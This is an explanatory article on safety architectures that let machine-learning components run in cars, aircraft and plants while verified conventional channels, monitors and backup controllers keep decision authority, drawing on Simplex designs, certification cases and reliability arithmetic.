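# Introducing machine learning into safety-critical systems while a conventional channel keeps the decision

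## What it means to keep the decision in a conventional channel

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill or injure people, such as the flight controls of an aircraft, the brakes of a car or the shutdown system of a chemical plant. Engineers normally specify how each part of such a system must behave, then verify that it does. With machine learning, a training procedure adjusts a neural network's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs fit a large set of examples. The network can learn to recognise pedestrians this way without anyone specifying how it should do so. Trained parts often do things that engineers could not have programmed by hand, but engineers often cannot show that these parts are safe enough to work alone. One response is to use the trained part but leave the final decision to a conventionally engineered part, which can refuse, correct or replace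 what the trained part does.

### A car with two obstacle detectors

*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes such a system for a self-driving car. Ordinary driving software runs the car, using neural networks to find and classify objects and a planner to choose the path. A second channel, with no learned part, runs alongside it. This channel uses lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. It separates obstacles from the ground by geometry and checks whether the car could hit any of them before stopping. If it finds such an obstacle and the networks have missed it, it brings the car to a full stop.

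The geometric detector is much cruder than the networks and cannot tell a lorry from a wall, but engineers can derive its detection limit in advance. It always registers an obstacle of height y at distance x if y ≥ ax + b, where a and b follow from the properties of the lidar. If a standard requires detection of everything taller than 10 cm, the inequality gives the greatest distance at which a 10 cm obstacle is sure to register. The car must be able to stop within that distance, which determines its top speed. With invented figures of 40 m for the guaranteed range, half a second for the delay and 6 m/s² for braking, the top speed is about 19 m/s, or 69 km/h. Below that speed, the argument that the car will not hit an obstacle does not depend on the neural networks, though it does depend on other conditions, including lossless communication in real time. The evidence for the whole arrangement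 comes from simulation, with real sensor data used only for the detector.

A *channel* is a path from inputs to action, and this car has two. The networks are *learned components*, parts whose behaviour comes from training on data. (Aviation drafts use the term "ML constituent", which *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (2026) defines as the model plus the data processing it needs to run.) The lidar path is the *conventional channel*, which engineers built from explicit requirements and can verify by established methods. *Decision authority* is the power to determine which action the system takes when the channels disagree. In this car, the lidar path has this authority, although the networks do nearly all the driving.

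Giving the conventional channel authority is useful only if it can bring the system to a safe state. A *safe state* is a condition in which the system can remain without danger; for the car, standing still usually qualifies. A moving car cannot stop instantly, so engineers also need the *safe set*, the states from which the conventional channel can still keep the system out of danger. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) defines this set exactly. From every state in the set, the conventional channel has at least one verifiably safe action that leads to another state in the set. A car heading for a wall ten metres away at motorway speed has left the set, and the conventional channel can no longer prevent a crash even if it has authority.

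A component's *assurance level* is the rigour of development it needs, set by how bad its failure could be. Civil aviation uses letters from A, the strictest, to E. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) explains that a single channel must meet both the assurance level and the permitted failure rate per hour that its function requires. A neural network working alone on a function whose failure would be catastrophic would therefore need level A. With two channels, the levels can differ. Typically, a simple monitor is at level A and the complex function it monitors is at level C.

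### Three arrangements with one description

Engineers say "the learned part does not decide" about quite different systems. In the mildest version, the learned component only advises. Its output goes to a person, or to the conventional channel as an additional input, and nothing moves until one of them acts on it. A wrong output that nobody catches does harm indirectly, for example when a pilot follows a bad suggestion or a conventional function calculates correctly from a wrong number. That harm can still be serious. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* assumes that a safety assessment would place the estimator at level C, even though it produces only a number and moves no control.

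In a stronger role, the learned layer proposes actions, and each must pass an *acceptance check*, a verified test, before it reaches the machinery. In the 2026 algorithm of Bansal and colleagues, the check compares the proposed action with the safety constraints. If the action fails, the learned layer receives the constraints and may try once more. If the second attempt also fails, the conventional channel substitutes its own safe action. A wrong output that passes the check takes full effect, so the safety argument depends on the check being sound, meaning that every action it approves is safe. The opposite mistake, rejecting a safe action, is a *spurious intervention* and reduces performance.

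In the third arrangement, the learned component acts by default but can be overruled. Its outputs go directly to the steering or control surfaces, while a *runtime monitor*, a verified function that runs during operation, checks for problems and can take over control. Any error that isn't caught affects the vehicle immediately and keeps affecting it. The overseer may also be a person. The European aviation regulator, EASA, has a Level 2 category that includes AI systems that automatically make decisions under human oversight.

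In theory, approval and overruling can be equivalent. Bansal and colleagues treat the car with two detectors as a special case of their proposal algorithm, where every refusal leads straight to the safe action. The two differ when the conventional side itself fails. If an action needs approval and the check has crashed, the action has no effect. But if actions proceed unless the monitor objects, a crashed monitor looks the same as one that has found no problem, and the car drives on with the neural networks in sole charge. Approval also comes before the action, while overruling comes after it, when the system may already be near the edge of the safe set. A claim that the learned part "does not decide" therefore means little until one knows what happens when the conventional part gives no answer.

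### Why established assurance fits learned components badly

This arrangement would be unnecessary if engineers could bring the learned component to the required level. The *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, states that conventional methods assume a designer can explain every aspect of the design. In practice, engineers document a chain from system requirements through software requirements and design to code and tests. A reviewer can trace any line of code to the requirement it serves, and any requirement to its code and tests.

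The chain breaks at a neural network's weights, because no single weight implements "detect a pedestrian at 50 metres". The behaviour comes from millions of weights together, and their values come from the training data. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau et al., 2021) counts this among the main differences from classical software, where instructions determine behaviour. The top of the chain is also weak. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (US National Academies, 2025) points out that it is unclear how one would even specify that an image contains a car. The data therefore serve as the specification, which is incomplete because nobody can collect an example of every input. For inputs between the examples, safety depends on the network interpolating sensibly.

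Aviation software standards also call for structural coverage, a measure of how much of the code the tests have exercised: every statement, every branch and, at the strictest level, every condition that can by itself change the outcome of a branch. This is informative for hand-written code, where an unexercised branch may contain untested behaviour. But the code that runs a neural network is mostly a loop of multiplications and additions with a simple function applied to each result. A few images will exercise all of it even if the weights are random, so a network that recognises nothing can still have complete coverage.

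Testing every possible input is infeasible. A greyscale picture of only 28 by 28 pixels, with 256 shades, has about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible versions, and a car's cameras deliver far larger pictures many times a second. A tester also cannot safely assume that similar inputs produce similar outputs. Bansal and colleagues cite an experiment in which changing one pixel drastically altered a network's output. Mathematical proof could in principle cover whole regions of inputs at once, but verifying even simple properties of deep networks is NP-complete, as Bansal and colleagues noted in 2022. In the worst case, the work required by every known method therefore grows unmanageably with the size of the network. The National Academies add that existing proof methods cover only restricted kinds of disturbance and do not scale to large networks.

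*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) reports that developers have shown learned components to be compatible with conventional assurance processes up to level C for select applications, including a classifier of runway signs. EASA, as quoted in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, intends to limit the criticality of AI systems at first. Assurance is harder above level C, where a failure could bring down the aircraft. For such functions, Fenn and colleagues found no broadly accepted way to determine the failure rates of learned components and no agreed way to demonstrate their assurance.

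### How much testing would be enough

Could one skip the explanations and simply test for long enough? Let p be the probability that a component fails in a single trial, and suppose that n trials are independent of each other and representative of real use. The chance of seeing no failure at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. After a clean record, a tester can reject with 95% confidence every value of p that would have made such a record less than 5% likely. The boundary lies where

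(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n.

Civil aviation commonly requires fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. If each hour of operation counts as one trial, 3/n falls to 10⁻⁹ only after 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years, without a failure. Rushby, in *Assurance For Increasingly Autonomous (IA) Safety Critical Systems*, puts feasible testing at about 100,000 hours. That much testing without a failure supports a bound of 3 in 100,000 per hour, which is 30,000 times the required rate. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, observe that even at the required rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a one in ten chance of such a failure in 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

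The classic papers reach the same limit by other arguments. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a required failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight, which is ten times stricter than 10⁻⁹ per hour. At that rate, the expected wait for the first failure is 1,141,550 years with one copy on test and 114 years with 10,000 copies. Fixing bugs during testing does not make the method feasible, because the rarest bugs that must be removed are also the slowest to appear. In the programs they examined, the last of these would typically take hundreds of thousands of years to appear.

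Littlewood and Strigini start instead from an observer with no prior opinion about the software. After t₀ hours without failure, this observer's probability that the software will survive a further t hours is t₀/(t₀ + t). After a thousand hours without failure, for example, the observer gives it an even chance of surviving the next thousand. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, the general industrial safety standard, also acknowledges the difficulty, even though the standard recommends probabilistic testing.

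These arguments concern ordinary software, and ordinary software flies passengers every day. What makes the difference is the second source of confidence that Rushby describes. Write q for the probability that a program contains no faults, and f for the probability that a faulty one fails in any given hour. The chance of surviving n hours is then

q + (1 − q)(1 − f)ⁿ.

The second term shrinks towards zero as the hours increase, but the first does not. If scrutiny of the requirements, the design and the code justifies q = 0.9, the program has at least a 90% chance of running for any number of hours without failure. That is not good enough by itself, since one aircraft type in ten would then carry a fault, so Rushby would add evidence from service, a few months at a time, while the fleet is small. Most of the confidence still comes from the scrutiny, and a learned component offers little to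 scrutinize, because it has no explicit requirements and no visible design from which to argue that q is high.

Simulators can run in parallel, so a million simulated cars could log 3 billion hours in about four months. The number of hours is then no longer the obstacle, but the result still depends on the two conditions in the derivation, above all that the trials are representative. Littlewood and Strigini warned that a program's measured reliability holds only for the environment in which it was measured. The National Academies describe the same problem for machine learning, where performance drops when the data in service differ from the training data, including when the training data came from a simulator. A flawless record in simulation therefore bounds the failure rate only in simulation. Retraining also changes the weights, so strictly speaking the failure-free hours came from a component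 that is no longer in use.

### What the conventional channel must be able to do

Given these limits, *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems* (Schneider, Reich and colleagues, 2024) concludes that systems with learned components typically need a safety concept that removes responsibility for safety from the learned channel. *Guards*, the verified checks around a learned component, need a higher degree of assurance than the component itself, so *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) excludes machine learning from them. Without machine learning, the conventional channel must either assess the learned component's action or supply an adequate one of its own, even though engineers adopted machine learning because they could not program the task by hand.

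Rushby answers that checking is much easier than doing. A lane-keeping system has to find the lane, while its monitor only has to check for obstacles ahead and oncoming traffic. He lists three fatal crashes of partly automated cars and says that monitors of this kind "would surely have prevented these", though he does not test that claim. The car with two detectors gives the idea firmer support. Bansal and colleagues show that a controller which must reach a destination without collision needs to know only which regions are occupied, not what occupies them. A detector that does not classify objects cannot fail the way one car's software did in a fatal accident they survey, when it kept changing its classification of a pedestrian and ended up ignoring her.

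Some safety questions cannot be reduced to a simple check. A monitor can easily check that a steering command is within the permitted range, but whether the command is safe depends on what is beside the car. Fenn and colleagues warn that range checks may not be enough, and that a more capable monitor is also more complex and harder to verify. Schneider and colleagues add that judging the risk in a traffic situation often requires AI-based perception. When it does, the check itself relies on AI and has the same difficulty it was meant to remove.

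Even a check that works restricts the system when nothing is wrong. The speed limit in the car example applies even on the many days when the networks make no mistake, and a detector that cannot classify objects will make the car brake for an empty cardboard box as it would for a child. In 2026, Bansal and colleagues wrote that the caution of their own earlier design can degrade performance substantially without any fault in the learned part, and they called the limited performance of safety monitors a major bottleneck for the whole approach. Unnecessary interventions can also reduce safety. A full stop in fast traffic risks a collision from behind, and Rushby counts false alarms as a danger as well as a nuisance.

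Replacement is hardest where no safe state exists. Rushby's example is Air France 447, the airliner that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its airspeed readings became unreliable and the autopilot disconnected. He says there was "no truly safe way to fly". Pilots in such a case are told to hold pitch and thrust. He thinks automation could do this or better, but notes that doing so falls outside standard certification concepts. Unlike a car's conventional channel, which can usually fall back on the brakes, an aircraft's has to keep flying in conditions where present automation returns control to the crew.

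## Learned components that advise or can only ask for caution

Developers have to prove less about a learned component when it can do less. Two roles give it very little influence. One is the advisory role described earlier. The other is a caution-only role, in which the component can trigger the safe action, such as stopping a car or shutting down a plant, but can never prevent or cancel it. In both roles, the conventional channel can still do everything it could before. However, people may follow bad advice without checking it, and a caution-only component may stop the system far too often.

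### A neural network that suggests cruising altitudes

An aircraft's most economical altitude changes during a flight, partly because the aircraft gets lighter as it burns fuel. Collins Aerospace, a US avionics manufacturer, has a Recommended Cruise Level function that suggests altitudes to the pilot, who decides whether to follow them. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer report in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that Collins built it as a compact neural network in place of an algorithm that needed heavy computation. The function has assurance level D, which covers failures with only minor effects.

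Collins did not need machine learning for this function. On a conference panel reported in *Certifying the Future* (Evans, 2025), Kyle Ford of Collins said that the function was not a new capability and that the goal was to test the certification path. That took more than a year of direct work with the FAA. Cofer had explained the reasoning in an earlier talk for Collins, *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), which listed "optimal flight level" among the simplest and least critical uses of machine learning in aviation. Such functions have conventional alternatives, and a network only saves memory or computing time. Because the task is so simple, engineers may also be able to show that the network does nothing unintended.

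Collins began the process by sending the FAA a white paper that described the network's architecture, its intended use and its *operational design domain*, the stated conditions in which the network has to work. The paper also described how Collins had collected and curated the training data, and which tools and parameters it had used in training. It included test results as evidence that the trained network met its accuracy and reliability requirements and the criteria of the advisory function.

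The FAA and Collins then agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the airworthiness rules and recorded the agreement in an issue paper, which the FAA uses to settle certification questions case by case. The approved paper, number SP06883WI-Q, applies to several Technical Standard Orders, the FAA's minimum performance standards for particular kinds of equipment. Collins did not get a lower assurance requirement just because the network was only one part of a larger piece of software.

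Bezzecchi and colleagues do not report how often, or by how much, the network disagrees with the algorithm it replaced, and they give no accuracy figures. Cofer works for Collins, so this is also partly the company's own account. The case is good evidence that a manufacturer and a regulator can agree on what to submit for a small network, but outsiders have little evidence of how well the network performs.

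Level D also avoids most of the difficulties that weights and structural coverage create. As Cofer describes it, the level treats software as a black box, and developers test whether it meets its requirements with very little attention to how it works inside and none to unintended functions. He suggested adding the operational design domain, the training and verification data and a basic description of the architecture. Collins's white paper listed much the same items.

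A function with a few numerical inputs is also far easier to test than one that reads images. Suppose a network has five inputs and engineers try 20 values of each. That gives 3.2 million (20⁵) combinations, and the old algorithm can supply the right answer for every one.

Engineers must still deal with the gaps between test points. Suppose the test weights are 100 kg apart and the suggested altitude changes by at most 2 feet per kilogram. Every weight in between is within 50 kg of a tested one, so its suggested altitude differs from a tested suggestion by at most 100 feet. If the correct altitude also changes by at most 2 feet per kilogram, the network's error can exceed its error at the nearest test point by at most 200 feet. The techniques Cofer lists include calculating such bounds and rounding every input to a value in the training data. Rounding limits or removes the problem of inputs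 between the training examples.

The FAA has told industry that it wants requirements for six characteristics of a trained model, and evidence that the deployed system meets them. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, these are:

- precision, or how closely the outputs match the expected outputs in the data;
- behaviour, both inside and outside the operational design domain;
- the expected error in use;
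- the statistical level of confidence in the output;
- sensitivity to small changes in the input;
- completeness of the data across all valid inputs.

Developers can quantify most of these for an altitude function, though Bezzecchi and colleagues do not say whether the FAA applied the list to Collins's network.

Ford stressed that Collins freezes such a model after training, so the same input always gives the same output. The test results therefore apply to the network that flies. But if the frozen network gives a wrong answer for some combination of weight and temperature, it will give that wrong answer on every flight where the combination occurs.

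Few companies have gone much further. Aerospace America's *AI Assurance and the Future of Aviation Operations* reports that Collins deliberately concentrates its early uses of AI where criticality is low, such as a system that watches the galley for open latches and tracks its stock. Reliable Robotics, which automates cargo aircraft, keeps AI out of its flight-critical software altogether. Its vice president Brandon Suarez called certifying AI "basically a non‑starter for a startup company", because there are no rules, procedures or standards to follow. The altitude function seems to support his view, since an established supplier spent over a year on it even though its failure would be minor.

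### Whether people catch wrong advice

The FAA and Collins chose level D because the function only makes recommendations and the pilot is always in the loop. The safety argument therefore depends partly on the pilot rejecting wrong advice. If the network gives wrong advice with probability w, and the pilot accepts wrong advice with probability a, wrong advice takes effect with probability wa. A pilot who accepts half of the wrong advice halves the risk, while reducing the risk a thousandfold would require pilots to reject 999 out of 1,000 wrong suggestions.

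Experiments have found that people often miss an automated aid's errors even when they have the information to catch them. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave students a simulated flight task with instruments that everyone could read and that were always correct. Some students also had an automated aid that monitored the instruments and recommended actions, and the aid was usually right. When the aid failed to announce an event, these students responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students working without it. When the aid recommended something wrong, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though the instruments contradicted it.

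These were students, but wrong advice also misleads professionals. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, tested 27 radiologists on 50 mammograms, with suggested classifications that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced group classified about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced group did better, at 82% and 46%, but was still much less accurate when the suggestion was wrong. Reading a mammogram takes more judgement than reading an altitude, so these percentages should not be applied to a cockpit, but they are a good reason to doubt any safety argument that simply assumes an expert will be alert to errors.

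The FAA's *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025) raises similar concerns, though it offers no data of its own. It lists over-reliance among the risks that grow with automation and warns that pilots who routinely use automation may lack the practice to do the task when the automation is unavailable. It also warns that traditional methods for assessing system failures ignore the range of pilot behaviour. Anna Dietrich, a standards consultant quoted by Aerospace America, said there is no quantitative consensus on how reliable the humans in these systems should be. Engineers who give the pilot decision authority therefore have no agreed failure rate for that part of the system.

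How much depends on the pilot varies with the kind of automation. The FAA framework defines four categories, and it applies them to individual tasks, because one aircraft can contain all four:

| Category | What the automation does | What remains for the pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Assistive | Helps with the task | Performs the task |
| Supervised | Performs the task under monitoring | Must notice undesired behaviour and correct it or take over |
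| Alternative | Performs the task without supervision while it is operating | Performs the task in conditions the automation cannot handle |
| Autonomous | Performs the task in all possible conditions | Has no means of performing it |

A function that suggests altitudes is assistive automation. The pilot can hold decision authority over both assistive and supervised automation, but supervised automation is much more demanding because the pilot has to notice a problem while the system is already acting. With alternative automation, nobody needs to be watching, and with autonomous automation, nobody could take over the task.

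A component that moves no controls can still be critical, as with the helicopter weight estimator. The framework separates control automation, such as an autopilot, from information automation, which calculates and presents information the pilot needs. In its experimental flight deck, Collins has been trying out a system that turns air traffic controllers' speech into text. A pilot who reads the wrong altitude in the transcript may fly to it. Aerospace America describes this as a domain where probabilistic "best guesses" are unacceptable. A pilot can check a suggested cruising altitude against charts and experience, but can check a transcript only by having heard the original message or asking for it again.

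Designers have tried to make people think before they accept advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested designs they called cognitive forcing with 199 participants. One such design had people make their own decision before seeing the AI's. These designs reduced over-reliance more than adding an explanation to the advice did, but participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. A cockpit version might ask the pilot to enter an altitude before the suggestion appears, but that would lose much of the workload saving that justified the function.

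The FAA recommends simpler designs with fewer modes, and asks developers to avoid words such as "teaming" and "assistant", which can give pilots a wrong idea of what a system can do. Both recommendations are sensible, but the framework includes no measurements of how much either one reduces over-reliance. Where possible, it is more reliable to have conventional software catch the errors that rules can describe. For example, a simple check can reject every altitude above the aircraft's certified ceiling, however tired the crew is. The pilot then only has to catch unwise suggestions that break none of these rules.

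### Triggering the safe action when either channel requests it

A caution-only component works even if nobody is paying attention to it. Engineers connect it to the conventional channel through *OR logic*, so the system takes the safe action if either channel triggers it. Let C be the set of situations in which the conventional channel triggers the action, and L the set in which the learned component does. The system acts in C ∪ L, which contains all of C however badly the learned component was trained. If the learned component never triggers the action, the system catches the same hazards it would catch without that component.

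This guarantee is unusually strong for one that needs no accuracy figure for the network and no argument about its training data. It does require separation, meaning the learned software must be unable to block the conventional channel's signal, use up its computing time or overwrite its memory. Engineers can verify this by ordinary methods. The guarantee holds only for the conventional channel as it stands, so they must also not relax that channel because the learned one seems to catch so much.

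*AND logic* takes the safe action only if both channels request it. The system then acts in C ∩ L, and the learned component can block a necessary stop by doing nothing. Suppose the conventional channel misses one hazard in 1,000 and the learned one misses one in 100. With AND logic the pair misses 10 to 11 hazards in 1,000, at least ten times as many as the conventional channel alone. With OR logic the pair misses only the hazards that both channels miss, which is at most one in 1,000 and lower if they tend to miss different ones.

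The labels AND and OR can mislead because they depend on which action they describe. If a train may depart only when both channels give permission, the rule is AND logic for departing but OR logic for stopping, since the train stays put if either channel withholds permission. In a true caution-only role, the conventional channel's decision must stand when the learned component gives no signal, and anyone reviewing such a design should check that it does.

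*Voting* is a compromise between the two. In a two-out-of-three arrangement, the system takes the safe action when at least two of three channels request it. A single faulty channel then can't cause a stop by itself or prevent one that the other two request. If each channel independently misses a hazard with probability m, the system misses it with probability 3m² − 2m³, or about three in a million when m is one in 1,000.

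Majority voting can let a learned component help block a stop, which takes it out of a caution-only role. With two conventional channels and one learned channel, the learned one decides the outcome whenever the other two disagree. If one conventional channel detects a hazard and the other misses it, the system does not stop if the learned channel fails to detect it too. Two learned channels can outvote a single conventional one. To keep the learned component in a caution-only role, engineers could have three conventional channels vote among themselves and then combine the result with the learned component's output through OR logic, so that either can trigger a stop.

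### The cost of unnecessary stops

OR logic also passes on every false alarm. Suppose the conventional channel trips spuriously once in 10,000 hours and the learned one once in 100 hours. When the false alarms are unrelated and brief, the rates add:

1/10,000 + 1/100 = 0.0101 per hour, or one spurious trip about every 99 hours.

The learned component causes about 99% of the unnecessary trips, so the conventional channel's good record barely affects the total. A plant running all year would go from less than one unnecessary shutdown to about 88. To keep the total at twice the original rate, the learned component would have to cause as few unnecessary shutdowns as the conventional channel does.

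That is a demanding standard for a network that processes data continuously. At ten images a second, 100 hours contain 3.6 million images, so even the noisy component in this example raises a false alarm on only one image in 3.6 million. To match the conventional channel, it would have to reduce that rate to one in 360 million.

AND logic would nearly eliminate the problem. If each false alarm lasts ten seconds and the two channels' false alarms are unrelated, they overlap about once in 180 million hours. Engineers troubled by false alarms may therefore find AND logic attractive, although it would let the learned component veto the conventional channel's alarms.

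A milder remedy is to ignore the learned component's request until it has persisted for several images. This prevents fewer false alarms than it would if errors on successive images were independent, because successive images are nearly identical and a shadow that looks like a person in one will probably look like a person in the next. Requiring three images in a row also delays the request. At ten images a second, the two further images take 0.2 seconds, in which a car at 20 m/s travels 4 metres. The conventional channel can still brake at once, because the delay affects only the learned component's request.

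A false alarm in a plant may stop production for a day, and restarting the plant has its own risks. On a road, the safe action can injure people directly. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a learned component brakes hard without cause once in 100 hours, and one such stop in 10,000 leads to a rear-end collision. The component then adds one collision per million hours. Suppose also that a real need for emergency braking arises once in 1,000 hours, and the conventional channel misses one in 10,000 of these. The learned component could then prevent at most one collision per ten million hours, so it would cause at least ten collisions for each one it prevented. Rear-end collisions are often less severe than hitting a pedestrian, which could change the conclusion, but this calculation is needed before anyone calls the component harmless.

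Designers who fear false alarms may also weaken the safe action itself. In the 2018 accident mentioned earlier, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (2019), in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, found that the software detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact but then held back braking for one second, in which a car at 40 mph covers about 18 metres. Uber had built in this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres.

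Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software was driving. That system could have served as a second channel able to stop the car. The company relied on the operator to intervene, and she had been looking at her phone. The learned software in this car did far more than ask for caution, but false alarms would put the same pressure on the designers of a caution-only component.

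Letting the learned component take a gentler action is often better than delaying a drastic one. For example, it might be allowed to slow the car, while only the conventional channel can command a full emergency stop. Slowing from 20 to 15 m/s cuts the braking distance at 6 m/s² from about 33 metres to 19, which leaves the conventional channel much more room if the hazard is real. Engineers can also limit how many times per hour the learned component may intervene. Once it reaches that limit, the car relies on the conventional channel alone.

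## Handing control to a verified backup controller

When a learned component only advises or requests caution, the conventional channel still runs the machine most of the time. Engineers who adopt machine learning for its performance usually want the learned component to run the machine nearly all the time, with a simpler controller taking over when necessary. The standard design is the *Simplex architecture*, which Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, set out in the 2001 paper *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. A high-performance controller normally runs the machine, although nobody has fully verified it. A *backup controller* is less capable but simple enough to verify. A verified monitor tracks the machine's state and switches to the backup before the machine reaches a state from which the backup can't recover. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time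 Reachability* (2022) compares this arrangement to a driving instructor's car, which has two steering wheels and two sets of brakes.

### Why a simple part can protect a complex one

In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha explains the idea with a program that sorts lists. Suppose engineers have verified a slow sorting program but can't verify a fast one. They let the fast program rearrange the list but prevent it from adding, deleting or changing any item. A verified check then runs through the list once to see whether it is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast program exceeds its time limit, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the output is always correct even if the fast program is faulty.

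Moving machines are harder to protect, because there is often no way to tell whether a steering command is correct. Sha argues that a command is safe to carry out, even if it may be incorrect, as long as the backup can recover from the state that results. The monitor rejects any command that might make recovery impossible and allows all others.

His example from service is the Boeing 777, which has no learned part. Its normal controller is new and sophisticated, while its secondary controller uses the 747's control laws, which had been in use for more than 25 years. He writes that the aircraft, when flown by the normal controller, should stay within the range of conditions that the secondary one can handle.

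One could instead build several complex controllers and let them vote. Foo, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of slides on Sha's paper of the same name, gives Sha's argument against spreading effort this way. Sha assumed that a program's reliability over a time t is

R = e^(−kCt/E),

where C is its complexity, E is the development effort and k is a constant. Suppose one team's program has a reliability of 90%. Three teams with a third of the effort each would produce programs at 0.9³, or about 73%. A majority vote among them would reach only 82%, even if their faults were unrelated. A program with a tenth of the complexity and the full effort would reach 99%. The formula is an assumption and Sha did not measure it, but it shows why he wanted a simple core in place of several complex versions.

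### One control cycle

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built a Simplex system for a Furuta pendulum, a rod that a motor must keep upright by swinging the arm to which it is hinged. A neural network with 769 weights and biases does the balancing. It runs under Linux in one compartment of a chip, while the conventional software runs in another under a real-time operating system. A *hypervisor*, software that divides one computer into isolated ones, keeps the two apart. Each cycle lasts 4 milliseconds:

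1. The conventional software reads the angles of the arm and the rod and works out how fast both are moving.
2. It sends these four numbers to the network. It also calculates a command of its own with the backup controller, which multiplies each deviation from upright by a fixed factor and adds the results.
3. The network returns a motor command.
4. The monitor, which runs every 2 milliseconds, checks that the network has delivered a fresh command and that the backup could still recover the rod from its present state.
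5. If both checks succeed, the conventional software passes the network's command to the motor. Otherwise it sends the backup's command.

The network has no direct connection to the motor or the sensors. Without that separation, a fault in the Linux compartment could move the arm regardless of what the monitor found.

### Why the switch must come early

The monitor needs to know the safe set, here the states from which the backup can still recover. For a car that approaches a fixed obstacle, simple mechanics gives the answer. A car at speed v that brakes at a rate b needs a distance of v²/2b to stop, so the safe set contains every combination of speed and distance d for which

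d ≥ v²/2b.

At 20 m/s with brakes that deliver 6 m/s², the edge of the set lies 400/12 = 33.3 m from the obstacle.

A monitor that waits until the car is 33.3 m away will switch too late. Sensing, computing and applying the brakes take time, and the learned controller is still driving during that time. Suppose the delay is τ = 0.3 s and the learned controller can accelerate at up to a = 3 m/s². In the worst case the car covers vτ + ½aτ² = 6.1 m and speeds up to 20.9 m/s before braking begins. From that speed it needs another 36.4 m, so the monitor must switch at

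d = vτ + ½aτ² + (v + aτ)²/2b ≈ 42.5 m.

If the monitor switched at 33.3 m instead, braking would start 27.2 m from the obstacle and the car would hit it at 10.5 m/s, or 38 km/h. Of the extra 9.2 m, 6 m covers the delay at constant speed, and the rest covers the possibility that the learned controller accelerates as hard as it can during the delay. Engineers can therefore shorten the extra distance by limiting the acceleration the learned controller may command.

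Kobayashi, Bondu and Ishikawa (2024), in *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement*, proved a rule of this kind for a car that must stop at a fixed point, with one lane and nothing in front of it. Their monitor chooses the controller for the next cycle during the current one, so it assumes full acceleration for two cycles and leaves the learned controller in charge only if the car could still stop in time afterwards. The 0.3 s in the example is two cycles of 0.15 s. They found the exact condition by attempting the proof and seeing what it required. Their software could not complete the proofs automatically, so they finished them all by hand. A second model added a lane change behind a car travelling at constant speed.

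### Three ways to work out the safe set

Few machines have a safe set that can be written in one line of algebra. One general method uses a *Lyapunov function*, a number calculated from the state that is zero at the desired state, positive elsewhere, and falls whenever the backup is in control. It behaves like the height of a ball in a bowl with friction. A ball that starts below a given height never rises above it, so engineers look for the highest level below which every state is safe. Usually the function has the form V = xᵀPx, where x lists the deviations from the desired state and P is a table of weights. All states with the same V form an ellipsoid. As Foo explains, engineers can compute the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the machine's limits and use its surface as the switching boundary.

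This work happens in advance, so the monitor has almost nothing left to compute. Nesti and colleagues scaled V for the pendulum so that the boundary lies at 1, and their monitor computed V in less than half a microsecond. The drawback is that an ellipsoid fits the true safe set poorly. It excludes many recoverable states, where the monitor will intervene unnecessarily.

The method also gives little information about how long a recovery takes. In *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, Adhikary and Dey (2026) design backup controllers that have to recover by a deadline, and look for the largest region in which the controllers can do so. They require V to fall by at least a fixed fraction in every cycle. At 10% per cycle, for example, V takes 22 cycles to fall from 1 to 0.1. Their method uses a linear approximation of the machine near its desired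 state. They note that the search is NP-hard for more general *barrier functions*, which only have to mark the edge of a region that the machine can't leave.

The monitor can instead decide when to switch by using *reachability analysis* during operation. This computes a set that contains every state the machine could reach within a given time, allowing for any disturbance up to a stated size. In *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*, the monitor switches to the safety controller if the car's reachable set touches an obstacle or another vehicle's reachable set. This method handles obstacles that nobody knew about in advance, but it can take a lot of computation. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, needed about 2 milliseconds on a laptop for seven simulated robots with simple linear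 motion, but they call the same kind of computation intractable at present for large nonlinear systems.

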